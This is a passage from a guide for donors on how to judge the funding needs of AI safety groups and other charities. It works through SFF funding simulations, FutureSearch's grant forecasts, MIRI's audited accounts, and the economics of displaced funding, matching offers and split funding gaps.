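Groups can also understate their needs by planning only for the money they expect. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute spent about $117,000 in 2017, after some government grants ended. Larks found this shockingly low for the amount of research it published. A donor who looked only for a gap between budget and income might have missed the institute's need for money, because a group that cuts its plans to match its income has no such gap. Asking what a group would do with twice its expected income can reveal plans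 it has not written down.

Mowshowitz objects to donors who consider only what their next dollar would do. If they give only when important work is in danger, groups have a reason to put their best work at risk, and those that run cheaply or protect their core projects lose out. He also thinks relieving a good group of constant fundraising is valuable in itself. His point about incentives is sound when donors give to the same groups year after year. But a donor can account for both points by rewarding careful budgeting and counting the staff time that larger reserves save, while still considering whether a group already has enough money for three years.

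### Lists of groups that could use more

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has tried to work out where the next few million dollars should go. In its 2024 round, twelve advisers helped to distribute about $19.9 million of Jaan Tallinn's money. Each drew curves showing how valuable every further dollar would be to each applicant. For *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), SFF staff simulated a budget that was $5 million or $10 million larger. They divided the extra money among the advisers according to how much Tallinn wanted to rely on each, and used the advisers' curves to see which groups would get it.

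The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the groups that would receive an extra $5 million or $15 million after a round of about $34.9 million. FAR AI, Palisade Research and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, appear on both lists. The lists are more useful than a ranking by reputation because they take into account what each group had already received in the round.

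| Group | 2024: from an extra $5M | 2024: from an extra $10M | 2025: from an extra $5M | 2025: from an extra $15M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $0 | $120,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| FAR AI | $110,000 | $260,000 | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| Palisade Research | $250,000 | $410,000 | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $320,000 | $640,000 | $90,000 | $290,000 |
| MIRI | not listed | not listed | $30,000 | $160,000 |

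The adviser who described the effects of Good Ventures' withdrawal also warned that the 2024 list was not very reliable, because the advisers were short of time and had thought less about hypothetical grants beyond the real budget. The same adviser would have been happy to raise a $250,000 grant to SecureBio, which works on biological risks, to $1 million. Yet the simulation allocated nothing to SecureBio from the first $5 million, though in 2025 it allocated $780,000.

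The lists also leave out many small top-ups. SFF included an amount only if it was at least $100,000 or at least 10% of what the group had requested. The 2024 amounts for an extra $5 million add up to about $2.9 million, and this threshold probably accounts for most of the difference. So the advisers might still have given something to a large group that isn't listed.

Mowshowitz's guide instead uses broad ratings of a group's need for money. "Low" means less than about $250,000 could probably cover the group's needs, "medium" means roughly $250,000 to $2 million, and "high" means the group could probably make good use of more than $2 million. He rates his confidence in each group separately. He rates the need for money as "high" for all five groups in the table and "medium" for Apollo Research and the Alignment Research Center.

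Mowshowitz thought MIRI could use over $2 million, but it would have received only $160,000 of SFF's extra $15 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Mowshowitz estimated how much a group could use well, while the SFF figure also reflects what its advisers thought of the alternatives. SFF had separately offered MIRI a matching grant of $1.6 million.

Mowshowitz relied heavily on quick judgments, and he left out groups he considered poor choices for further gifts, so a donor can't learn from his guide which groups to avoid. He discloses that it also includes his own group and others he has ties to. He had no time to update it in 2026, so a donor should treat its funding ratings as a year old.

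### Forecasting what a grant would change

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, has tried to estimate the effect of grants directly. Its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 AI safety proposals open on 31 July 2026, with funding goals from $50,000 to $2.9 million. For each, the company chose an outcome that would show that outsiders valued the work, such as a government document citing it. Its AI system estimated the chance of that outcome by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, part of the goal or all of it.

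If a careful donor gives to a project, that is evidence the project was already good, so an ordinary forecast would rise even if the money changed nothing. FutureSearch instead had its system estimate what the donor's decision would cause, including how other funders might respond. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. The last column below divides the gain in percentage points by the size of the grant.

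| Group | Outcome | Full grant | Chance with no gift | Chance with full grant | Points per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 lawmakers outside the US back its campaign | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 0.31 |
| AI Safety Camp | Safety groups adopt two of its projects | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 2.0 |
| AI Futures Project | Officials use its new materials in two settings | $456,000 | 43% | 52% | 0.20 |
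| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official proceedings cite its journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 0.18 |
| Timaeus | Two outside groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.05 |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents rely on its research | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 0.03 |

ControlAI had the largest forecast gain of the 18, and Timaeus and Tarbell had the smallest. In the forecasts, each extra dollar also helps less as a grant grows. ControlAI's first $250,000 was forecast to raise its chance by 15 points, and the next $750,000 by only another 16.

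Some outcomes are much harder or more important than others, so the last column is not a ranking. A gain may be small because other funders would pay, because the outcome is likely anyway, as with Tarbell, or because something other than money holds the project back. A group could also be very short of money for good work that no official will cite by 2028.

Nobody can check these forecasts against events until the end of 2028. Even then, each group will have received only one of the three levels of funding, so nobody will see what would have happened at the other two. The results could show whether events FutureSearch gave a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time, but not whether the forecast of a 31-point gain for ControlAI was right.

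FutureSearch says its system has beaten leading AI agents on thousands of other questions, which is some evidence of forecasting skill. But when it gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, the two systems' estimates for what would happen without a gift often differed widely. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which is trying to prove how developers trained their models, FutureSearch estimated 11% and Claude Code 28%. That difference is larger than the 16 points FutureSearch expected a full grant of $2.47 million to add. FutureSearch also didn't contact the applicants. Its results are best used to find questions to ask a group, such as why more money would barely change the uptake of its work.

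### MIRI's accounts, read in full

MIRI publishes audited accounts and held a large fundraiser in December 2025, so an outsider can compare its stated need with what happened next. It spent most of its history on technical research, but now campaigns for an international halt to developing AI far more capable than people and studies how governments could enforce one.

In its 2025 appeal, MIRI expected to end the year with $10 million if it raised nothing more, and to spend about $8 million in 2026. Two years at that rate would cost $16 million, so it aimed to raise the remaining $6 million. It also had a stretch target of $10 million, for faster hiring and more experiments.

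MIRI's $6 million gap came mostly from its choice of a two-year reserve. It would have needed $12 million for the 18-month reserve that Larks considered reasonable, and would have been only $2 million short. It would have had $2 million more than it needed for a 12-month reserve like the Center on Long-Term Risk's. By its own projections, MIRI could operate for 15 months without another donation, so its survival was not in doubt.

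The table's figures come from MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*. "Money held" means cash, investments, cryptocurrency and donations MIRI was due to receive.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $6.5 million | $7.7 million |
| Donations and grants | $0.6 million | $2.3 million |
| Money held at year-end | $15.0 million | $12.1 million |
| Part of this under donors' restrictions | $6.3 million | $0.2 million |
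| Money free for general use | $8.7 million | $12.0 million |

Donations and grants covered only 9% of MIRI's spending in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Investment gains helped, but MIRI was mainly spending large gifts from 2020 and 2021. It could do that for a while, but it had less and less time before its reserves ran out.

MIRI's total net assets fell by $3.1 million in 2025, before an accounting adjustment, even though its accounts show a $3.0 million surplus in unrestricted money. The surplus arose because about $6.1 million that MIRI already held became free to spend when a time restriction ended. A donor should therefore look at the total for all funds, and then check separately how much the group can spend now.

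MIRI's forecasts of its spending were somewhat low. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and spent $6.5 million. In December 2025 it estimated that it would spend about $7.1 million that year, and the audited figure was $7.7 million. Although total spending rose in 2025, spending on staff salaries fell from $4.3 million to $3.9 million, while payments to contractors roughly doubled to $1.5 million.

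MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from SFF, which together made up 57% of the target. Donors had given only about $515,000 before 25 December, so anyone judging the appeal on Christmas Eve would have badly underestimated the result. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million to meet the target, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. The anonymous donor might have given less if December's donors had given more.

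At least $1.1 million of the fundraiser's total doesn't appear in MIRI's 2025 income, so MIRI probably counted that money in 2026. Adding this and the two large gifts to the $12.0 million gives about $26 million. If MIRI spends $8 million to $10 million in 2026, it will end the year with $16 million to $18 million, not counting any other income. That would last about 27 months at the lower rate of spending and 19 months at the higher one.

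MIRI probably had enough money for its existing work in December 2025, but may not have had enough to expand. It is even less likely to be short of money in December 2026, and a gift of $10,000 would most likely go into its reserves. The case for a large gift depends on whether MIRI has found people it wants to hire and whether its spending is growing towards $10 million or more.

This verdict could be wrong. MIRI may have expanded faster than it planned, and its audited accounts for 2026 won't appear for about a year. It held $9.3 million in shares at the end of 2025, and a 30% fall in their value would have cost it about four months of spending. The $10 million from Moskovitz is also more than a third of the $26 million, so MIRI's position depended heavily on one person's decision.

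A donor also cannot tell from the accounts whether MIRI's work is a good use of money. Under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), one commenter asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years, noting that it had kept much of its past work secret. Larks had stopped giving to MIRI in 2019 for a similar reason. MIRI's published papers and public campaigns are now easier to examine, but a donor still has to decide what they are worth.

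### Questions for a group

A donor can ask most groups the following questions in a short email or call.

- How much money do you hold today that you are free to spend, how much did you spend last year, and what do you expect to spend in each of the next two years?
- Which grants have funders promised but not yet paid, and when does your largest grant end?
- What would you do with a gift of this size that you otherwise wouldn't do? What about one ten times as large?
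- Have you interviewed anyone you want to hire but can't pay, and who would supervise them?
- What did you ask for last year, how much did you raise, and what did you give up as a result?
- Which funders have turned you down recently, what reasons did they give, and may a donor contact them?
- What would you plan if you expected twice as much money?
- How much would you have to raise before you told donors to give elsewhere?

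## When a gift displaces other money

A group can be short of money and still gain little from a gift, because other funders may respond by giving it less. This effect is called *displacement*, or "funging" (from "fungible") among donors. The opposite effect, in which a gift causes others to give more, is called *crowding in*, or leverage. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) illustrates both with a wedding list. Once a great-aunt has bought the toaster, no other guest will buy one, but if guests have bought six of the twelve place settings, somebody may decide to complete the set.

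Because the other funder will spend the displaced money on something else, the expected value of a donated dollar is

value per dollar = (1 − q) × V + q × W

Here q is the chance that another funder would have paid for the project, V is the good a dollar does in the project, and W is the good a dollar does wherever the other funder spends it instead. Donors should judge both V and W by their own values, not the other funder's.

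If the other funder would have paid for only part of the project, q can stand for the share of the gift that replaces that funder's money. If the other funder would have paid six months later, the gift still has some value because it lets the work start six months sooner, even though it displaces that funder's money in the end.

### GiveWell's malaria estimates

GiveWell publishes its guesses at q and W for seasonal malaria chemoprevention, a programme that gives young children monthly courses of preventive medicine during the malaria season. In Sokoto State, Nigeria, it sees a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders, the Global Fund and the US President's Malaria Initiative, would pay in its place. In Togo it puts the chance at 65%. It estimates that the money would otherwise do about 14% as much good. A grant therefore keeps the following fractions of its apparent value:

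- Sokoto: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.83
- Togo: 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14 = 0.44

GiveWell's final estimates differ by more than displacement alone would explain. In Sokoto, it rates the programme at around 30 times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor people, and in Togo at 11 times. That is a ratio of 2.7, whereas displacement alone would produce a ratio of 1.9. Other differences between the two places must account for the rest, possibly including the death rate. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) puts a young child's yearly chance of dying from malaria at 0.3% to 0.7%, depending on the location.

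The 14% is also an approximation. GiveWell's staff value displaced Global Fund money at about 4.5 times cash, whichever programme it would have gone to. If the Togo programme is worth 11 times cash after displacement, the formula implies it was worth about 23 times cash before. The displaced money is then worth a fifth of the programme, and displacement removes 52% of the value, very close to the 51% GiveWell reports for the worst-affected location. It is therefore better to estimate W directly than to assume it is a fixed share of V. A donor loses less by displacing someone else's money from a weaker project.

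All these chances are guesses. When a reader asked why GiveWell had chosen 20% rather than 5% or 80%, a staff member agreed that the estimates were "necessarily subjective". GiveWell has occasionally checked whether other funders paid for programmes it had turned down, and hopes to do so more often. For Burkina Faso, its best guess is that displacement cuts the programme's value by 43%, with a middle range of 23% to 64%. Varying displacement within that range moves the final estimate between 11 and 24 times cash. Of the uncertainties GiveWell lists for the programme, only the one about malaria deaths has a larger effect.

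The chance that someone else will pay can also change within weeks. After the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025, GiveWell (2025) saw a "substantial risk" that it would either miss urgent gaps or fill gaps that another funder would have filled. It made some grants recoverable, so that it could get the money back if the usual funder returned. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps* (2025) describes about $3.2 million in recoverable grants and reallocated funds, which paid for campaign preparations in six African countries. American funding resumed in time for the campaigns in every country but Cameroon. A donor can similarly guarantee a salary at an AI safety group, on the condition that the group returns the money if a foundation later agrees to pay.

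### A funder with similar aims

In AI safety, the funder most likely to replace a donor's gift usually cares about AI safety too, and would probably spend the saved money on another project in the field. Suppose that Elm, an invented group, wants to study how well AI models can hide their abilities from testers. A donor sees a 70% chance that a foundation will pay if the donor doesn't, and thinks the foundation's next-best project is 60% as good as Elm's. The gift keeps

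0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72

of its apparent value. Displacement is slightly more likely here than in Togo, but the gift keeps far more of its value because the foundation has a good alternative. The table gives the fraction that a gift keeps in other cases.

| Chance that another funder would pay | Its alternative is worthless | Its alternative is 14% as good | Its alternative is 60% as good | Its alternative is 90% as good |
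|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

The expected loss is q × (V − W), where q is the chance that another funder would have paid for the project, V is the project's value, and W is the value of what that funder would support instead. The loss therefore cannot exceed the difference in value between the two projects. If the other funder's alternative is nearly as good, the donor loses little even when that funder was almost certain to pay. In a field where funders have similar aims, asking what the other funder would support next is often more useful than asking only whether someone else would have funded the project, as many donors do.

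The best guide to W is usually the other funder's *funding bar*, the lowest expected value at which it will still make a grant. The value of its average grant is a poor guide because its best projects are already funded, so any savings go to the next project on its list. If the funder has more money than good applications, it may keep the savings for years, and W then depends on what it can buy with them later.

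W can change quickly, as Coefficient Giving's published bars for its global health and wellbeing work show. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) put the bar at roughly 9 times GiveWell's cash benchmark, and expected GiveWell's weakest grants to be about equally good. A donor who displaced Coefficient's money from one of those grants would have lost almost none of the gift's value. Seven months later, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) lowered Coefficient's bar to about 4.5 times the benchmark. GiveWell's bar was by then 6 times the benchmark, so a donor who displaced Coefficient's money at that margin would have lost a quarter of the gift's value. Coefficient's larger grant was meant to bring the two bars closer.

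These comparisons are rough even when funders try to measure everything in the same units. In 2025 Coefficient changed its conversion between GiveWell's units and its own by 44%, enough to turn a small loss from displacement into a gain. AI safety has no equivalent of the cash benchmark, so a donor has to compare particular projects by judgement.

Displacement is also easy to confuse with the falling value of extra money. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) notes that the grant was about as large as everything GiveWell expected to give away that year. In the discussion under *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026), one reader concluded that other donors were now free to give elsewhere. Another replied that GiveWell's total was not fixed, because GiveWell could make more grants if it received more money. If the second reader is right, other people's gifts still add to the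 total but pay for weaker programmes, which lowers V in the formula and leaves q unchanged.

A donor can also use the formula to compare projects. Suppose Elm's study is worth 100 points and a study by Fir, another invented group, is worth 80. The foundation's alternative is worth 60, and the foundation has a 70% chance of funding Elm but only a 10% chance of funding Fir. A gift to Elm is then worth 72 points and the same gift to Fir is worth 78. Fir is the better choice if the chance that the foundation would fund Elm is above 55%, so the donor needs only enough evidence to tell whether that chance is above or below 55%.

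### Crowding in and matching offers

GiveWell illustrates crowding in with a hypothetical programme to treat children for parasites. A drug company will donate $3 million of medicine, but only if somebody else pays to deliver it. A funder who pays for delivery can take some credit for the medicine too.

The credit should not be for the medicine's full value if the company would have done something else useful with it. If each dollar given causes other funders to add c dollars, the value of that dollar is

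value per dollar = V + c × (V − W)

Suppose a donor's $100,000 leads a second funder to give Elm $50,000, and the second funder's usual grants are 60% as good. Then c is 0.5, and each dollar is worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 times V. A donor who added the two sums would get 1.5. The correction can also be negative. GiveWell lowers its estimate for Burkina Faso by 0.3% to account for money that its grant draws into the malaria programme, presumably because that money would have done slightly more good elsewhere.

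Matching offers are the most common way to try to attract other donors' money, and AI safety groups often receive them from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that the match replaces some or all of an ordinary grant. In its example, a group asks for a basic grant of $35,000 and a two-to-one match on up to $50,000 of donations. If SFF's process awards it $100,000, the group gets $35,000 outright and can claim the other $65,000 by raising $32,500 from outside donors.

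Under this match, a $1,000 gift brings in another $2,000 only if the group would otherwise have raised less than $32,500. If other donors would have claimed the whole match anyway, the gift adds only $1,000. Suppose there is an 80% chance of that, and the matching money would otherwise go to projects 60% as good. Each dollar given is then worth 1 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.16 times V, not the 3V a donor might expect from the offer.

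SFF's matching rules don't separate donations prompted by the match from those that would have come anyway. A donation counts if the money arrives after SFF announces the match, even if the donor had already promised it or had never heard of the match. SFF also gives extra weight to applicants who accept a match, because it credits the pledge with the outside money the match is expected to attract. A group that already has firm promises could therefore gain that extra weight without attracting any new money. SFF lets groups guard against this by excluding regular donors from the match.

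Still, the condition appears to be real. SFF pays only after a group has documented its donations, though the pledges are not legally binding. Some charities advertise a match that a wealthy supporter will pay in full whatever happens, and in that case c is zero. A donor can check by asking what would happen to the matching money if the group missed its target. Even when a match is real, donors may give less of their own money because of it. As of 2016, economists had not settled whether people who expect a match give half as much as they otherwise would, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016*.

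MIRI's 2025 fundraiser shows how hard it is to work out afterwards what a small gift added. Donors gave about $200,000 more than SFF's $1.6 million in matching money. If the match was one to one, MIRI could have lost any single gift smaller than this surplus and still claimed the whole match. But donors in the last few days couldn't have known that. MIRI received $582,000 on 31 December alone, and its first count in January came to just over $1.6 million.

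The anonymous $2.9 million gift that later completed the target raises a similar problem. If its donor planned to fill whatever gap remained, an extra dollar given in December would have reduced the later gift by a dollar, or by two dollars if SFF matched it. December's donors would then have saved the anonymous donor money without increasing MIRI's total. If the donor had decided on $2.9 million in advance, the December gifts added their full value. If the donor was impressed by how many people had given, the December gifts may also have prompted some of the $2.9 million. Only the anonymous donor could say which is true.

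### Earmarked gifts

Displacement also happens inside a single group. Hawthorn, an invented group, has $1 million to spend as it likes and plans to put $300,000 into testing AI models and $700,000 into policy work. A donor who cares only about testing gives it $100,000 for that purpose. Hawthorn spends the whole gift on testing, as promised, but it now needs only $200,000 of its own money for the testing it had planned, so it moves the other $100,000 to policy. Testing still gets $300,000, and the donor has in effect paid for policy work.

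The same formula applies, with q as the chance that Hawthorn would have paid for the work from its general funds and W as the value of its next priority. A donor who trusts Hawthorn's judgement loses little, though giving without conditions would have meant less bookkeeping. If the donor earmarked the money because they thought the policy work was useless, nearly all the value of the gift is lost to them.

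An earmark is effective when it pays for something the group would not have done with its own money. If the donor gave $400,000 for testing, Hawthorn would have to spend at least $100,000 more on testing than the $300,000 it had planned. A smaller donor can ask to see the budget with and without the gift, or ask Hawthorn to agree in writing to keep its own $300,000 in the testing programme. Anyone paying for a post on machine intelligence at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2011 would have needed to ask whether the institute already planned to create one.

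### The giver's dilemma

A donor can also react to another funder's plans. In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014), Holden Karnofsky gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both want to support a charity and are each willing to fill its whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to fill the gap, they can give their own money to something else. Both therefore have a reason to hide their intentions and wait.

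Suppose Alice and Bob have $100,000 each, and the charity needs $100,000. Alice thinks filling the gap is worth 100 points, her own second choice 60, and Bob's second choice 30. Bob also values filling the gap at 100, but puts his own second choice at 60 and Alice's at 30. The table shows the total good Alice thinks they do, if money beyond the charity's needs is worth nothing.

| | Bob fills the gap | Bob funds his second choice |
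|---|---|---|
| Alice fills the gap | 100 | 130 |
| Alice funds her second choice | 160 | 90 |

Alice and Bob each do best when the other pays. If both hold out until it is too late, they get the worst result in the table. Karnofsky proposes that they be honest and pay half each. Each then counts 145 points: 100 for the charity, 30 for half of their own second choice and 15 for half of the other's.

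One reader suggested that Alice and Bob could do better by pooling what they know and agreeing on the next-best cause. If both valued it at 60 points, the total would be 160 whoever paid, and neither would have a reason to wait. The dilemma arises because each donor thinks the other's second choice is worse than their own, which means W is low.

GiveWell faced a real version of this problem that year, when a donor told it of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should raise no more than $6.3 million in total, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own target, it would have recommended $1 million less from others, and SCI would still have received $6.3 million. If the donor had not told GiveWell about the gift until the end of the season, SCI would have received $7.3 million, so counting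 the gift in full would have penalised the donor for being open.

GiveWell raised its target to $6.8 million, the midpoint between its original $6.3 million and the $7.3 million that the donor could have reached by waiting. The donor's $1 million therefore added $500,000 to SCI's income and displaced $500,000 that GiveWell's other donors could give elsewhere. The donor agreed that this was fair. A reader proposed weighting the compromise by the size of each side's gifts, which would have increased SCI's income by only about $220,000. The theory does not determine which of these answers is correct, but the midpoint gave the next large donor less reason to hide a gift.

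### Waiting, full funding and splitting

A foundation can't negotiate like this with thousands of small donors, so it needs a general policy. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared several such policies for Good Ventures. In the table, an invented charity has a funding gap of $10 million, and small donors are ready to give it $3 million.

| Large funder's policy | Large funder gives | Charity receives | What one more dollar from a small donor adds |
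|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then fill whatever is left | $7 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| Fill the whole gap at the start | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing useful, so small donors go elsewhere |
| Match small donors dollar for dollar | $3 million | $6 million | $2 |
| Split: pay half the gap and no more | $5 million | $8 million | $1 |
| Split, then fill half of what is left | $6 million | $9 million | 50 cents |

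If a large funder waits to see what others give and then covers the rest, it spends as little as possible while the charity still gets everything it needs, but small donors have no effect on the charity's income. Their gifts to the charity in effect support the large funder's whole portfolio, just as a gift earmarked for one part of a group can in effect support the whole group. Small donors who noticed this would stop giving. Karnofsky thought that many would not notice, and that it would be wrong to rely on their misunderstanding.

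Full funding is more open, because small donors can see that the charity has enough. But it leaves the large funder to pay for everything, and Karnofsky feared that other donors would learn to avoid any cause that Good Ventures entered. Matching gives small donors a strong incentive to give, but it also lets them decide how much the large funder gives and to whom.

GiveWell chose *splitting*, in which a large funder commits to cover only a fixed share of a funding gap, so that smaller gifts still add to the total. It made an exception for $24.9 million of needs it thought too important to risk leaving unfunded. The large funder's total was to be either the full $24.9 million or half of a wider set of good opportunities, whichever was larger. Half of the wider set was larger, at about $44.4 million. GiveWell then recommended filling gaps in order of priority until the money ran out, so a small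 donor couldn't assume that exactly half of each charity's gap was still open.

Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, had not come across splitting before GiveWell described it to him, but he considered it defensible. The large funder moves first and leaves everyone else a clear target, without talking to each of them. In experiments, he said, people do eventually respond when their contributions stop mattering, but it takes time. This suggests that a foundation could wait and fill gaps for a year or two without visible loss, and then find that small donors had left. Ali and GiveWell also discussed the compromise in the table's last row, which fills more of the gap but halves the effect of each small gift.

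Good Ventures dropped this way of setting its grants to GiveWell's charities after a year. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) still favoured splitting for the hardest coordination problems, but he had changed his mind about W. His "very tentative, unstable guess" was now that the last dollar Good Ventures would ever give would do more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities. If so, a small donor who displaced Good Ventures' money from those charities would have increased the total good done, at least by Karnofsky's standards.

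Outside GiveWell's top charities, Open Philanthropy usually filled the funding gaps it considered important rather than splitting them with other donors, though it often avoided supplying too much of one group's budget. A donor to an AI safety group therefore shouldn't assume that a large funder has left a fixed share for others. The donor can ask both the group and the funder whether the funder's grant is already final, and whether it would have been larger if the group had raised less.

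### Gaps that carry over

Carl Shulman, a researcher who did some consulting for GiveWell, pointed out that splitting works as promised only if a charity's unfilled gap doesn't carry over to the next year. Suppose it does carry over, and a large funder pays half of the gap every December. If a small donor gives $100, the charity starts the following year needing $100 less, so the large funder gives it $50 less. The year after, the funder gives another $25 less, and then another $12.50. After three years, the large funder has given $87.50 less in total, so the $100 gift has added only $12.50 to the charity's funding.

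The outcome is better for the donor if some needs lapse before anyone meets them. If a share d of the unfilled needs lapses each year and the large funder pays half of the rest, the part of a gift that is never displaced is

2d ÷ (1 + d)

| Share of unfilled needs that lapse each year | What a $100 gift adds in the end |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| 10% | $18 |
| 25% | $40 |
| 50% | $67 |
| All | $100 |

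Donors have reason to look for needs that won't wait. If a group can't pay a good candidate this month, the candidate takes another job, and a grant next year can't undo that. But a group that wants to expand or hold larger reserves will still want to next December, when a large funder may pay for it. Shulman added that a charity which knows when each need will lapse can meet the most urgent ones first, so that almost none lapse. A gift is therefore most likely to matter when a deadline surprises the charity.

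Karnofsky had already accepted in 2014 that a gift might reduce what Good Ventures gave the following year, but he thought the link was very loose, because circumstances change so much and Good Ventures tends to give round sums. In 2015 he was careful to tell a reader only that a donation would have its full effect "this year". One of Shulman's readers argued, and Shulman agreed, that a gift can also have the opposite effect, because a young charity that gets more money grows faster and so has more room for funding later. This could be important in AI safety, where a first grant often determines whether a group exists a year later.

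Shulman did not think displacement was necessarily bad, since he suspected that Good Ventures might well have better uses for its money than malaria nets. He objected to telling donors that splitting avoided displacement when it might not over several years. He suggested, among other remedies, that the large funder pay half of only the new needs each year, so that a gift made this year would not reduce its later grants.

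### Hoffman's objections

Ben Hoffman, a blogger, argued that Good Ventures should not have been splitting funding gaps with other donors at all. He thought it had far more money than it could use well and was leaving good charities short to protect its bargaining position. In *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism, part 3*, he compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. In his view, Good Ventures could cooperate by filling the gaps and trusting other donors to spend their own money well. He saw no reason to assume, before anyone had asked them, that they would shirk.

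The comparison is inexact because each player in a prisoner's dilemma does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, while Alice would rather fill the gap herself than see it go unfilled. But Hoffman's main point doesn't depend on whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. He was arguing that a large funder should find out how other donors behave before it guards against them.

*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* summarizes Hoffman's case. Karnofsky replied below it, denying that splitting funding with other donors was a betrayal. He said Good Ventures had tried to reach the arrangement it would have agreed on with small donors if it could have talked to them all. He also worried that full funding would be hard to reverse once other donors had left.

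Hoffman's second complaint was that half was far too small a share for Good Ventures. It had about $10 billion to give, or $500 million a year over 20 years, while GiveWell's other donors gave around $40 million in 2015. A share proportional to those sums would have been about 93%. Even allowing for 2015 being an unusually good year for other donors, Hoffman put Good Ventures' fair share well above 80%. Karnofsky answered that he expected small donors to give more over time, and that a share based on their current giving would reward them for giving less. He had chosen 50% partly because it was plainly arbitrary, so nobody could suspect GiveWell of basing it on a forecast of other people's gifts.

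Karnofsky's reply is convincing about incentives but less convincing about the size of the share. An arbitrary share of 80% would have been just as independent of what small donors did, and it would have filled more of the gap.

Hoffman also thought that splitting misled people, because a charity with an unfilled gap looks as if nobody can afford to fill it. Karnofsky replied that GiveWell had explained openly why the gap was there. He said most donors simply believed that their gift would buy nets that nobody would otherwise buy, which he thought was about as accurate as a simple account could be. He was right over a single year, but if Shulman's argument about later years is also right, the simple account overstated what a gift achieved.

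The disagreement behind these exchanges was about what each side would do with the money it saved. In the invented example of a $10 million gap, suppose a dollar is worth one point at the charity. If the large funder and small donors split the funding, the charity gets $8 million and the large funder keeps $5 million for later. If the large funder fills the whole gap, the charity gets $10 million and small donors use their $3 million elsewhere.

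| Value of the large funder's later spending, per dollar | Value of small donors' alternatives, per dollar | Total under splitting | Total under full funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 12.5 million points | 10.9 million points |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 10.5 million points | 11.8 million points |

Karnofsky's view in 2015 was close to the first row. He thought Good Ventures' last dollar would do slightly less good than a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities, and that most small donors would switch to much worse causes. Hoffman doubted that Good Ventures could spend so much money so well, and had more faith in other donors. Karnofsky said GiveWell had a good idea of what most of its donors would otherwise have done, but he published no figures in his reply. Hoffman proposed surveying those donors, which would have been a cheap way to test the claim.

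A commenter on Hoffman's site objected that two donors who like the same charity and cooperate fully would not leave one of them to pay for all of it. Hoffman replied that the large funder could give part of the money, watch what others gave, and then fill the gaps. That is close to the waiting policy that GiveWell had rejected, and small gifts would again have no effect on the charity's total. Hoffman could accept this because he wanted donors to trust one another with the savings. A donor who doesn't trust the large funder's other choices would face the original problem again.

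Hoffman thought large funders crowd out attention even more than money. He knew of several people who had decided not to investigate a promising project because they didn't want to get in Open Philanthropy's way. He asked it to publish lists of what it was investigating, what it had dropped and why, and what it had rejected because money was not the limiting factor. Such lists would be just as useful to AI safety donors, who often can't tell whether Coefficient Giving has turned a group down or has never looked at it. If each donor assumes someone better informed has already checked, a good project may go unfunded even though several of them would have paid for it.

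## What has been measured about replaced and lost research money

A donor usually has to guess how likely another funder is to step in. Economists have been able to study the effects of missing a grant in medical research, because the main American funder keeps records of both the applicants it refuses and those it funds. They found that established scientists who miss a grant publish almost as much as those who win one, but that some of their junior staff leave if money arrives even a few weeks late.

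### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks reviewers to score each application, and mostly funds the best-scoring ones until the money runs out. Applicants who score just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally good, so any later difference between them probably comes from the grant. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) makes this comparison using applications from 1980 to 2000, including 54,742 for standard research grants, which averaged about $1.7 million.

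Unsuccessful applicants published about 14 papers over the next five years, and receiving a grant added roughly one paper, an increase of 7%. The journal version, *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011), gives the same figures.

Jacob and Lefgren estimated the effect of winning a grant in two ways. Comparing all the applicants, with adjustments for their scores and track records, gave 1.2 extra papers. This is probably too high, because winners may be better in ways the records don't show. Using the funding cutoff gave 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.8. This is probably too low, because the applicants who just succeeded had published less than their rivals in the ten years before they applied. The effect could be zero, but is unlikely to be more than three papers.

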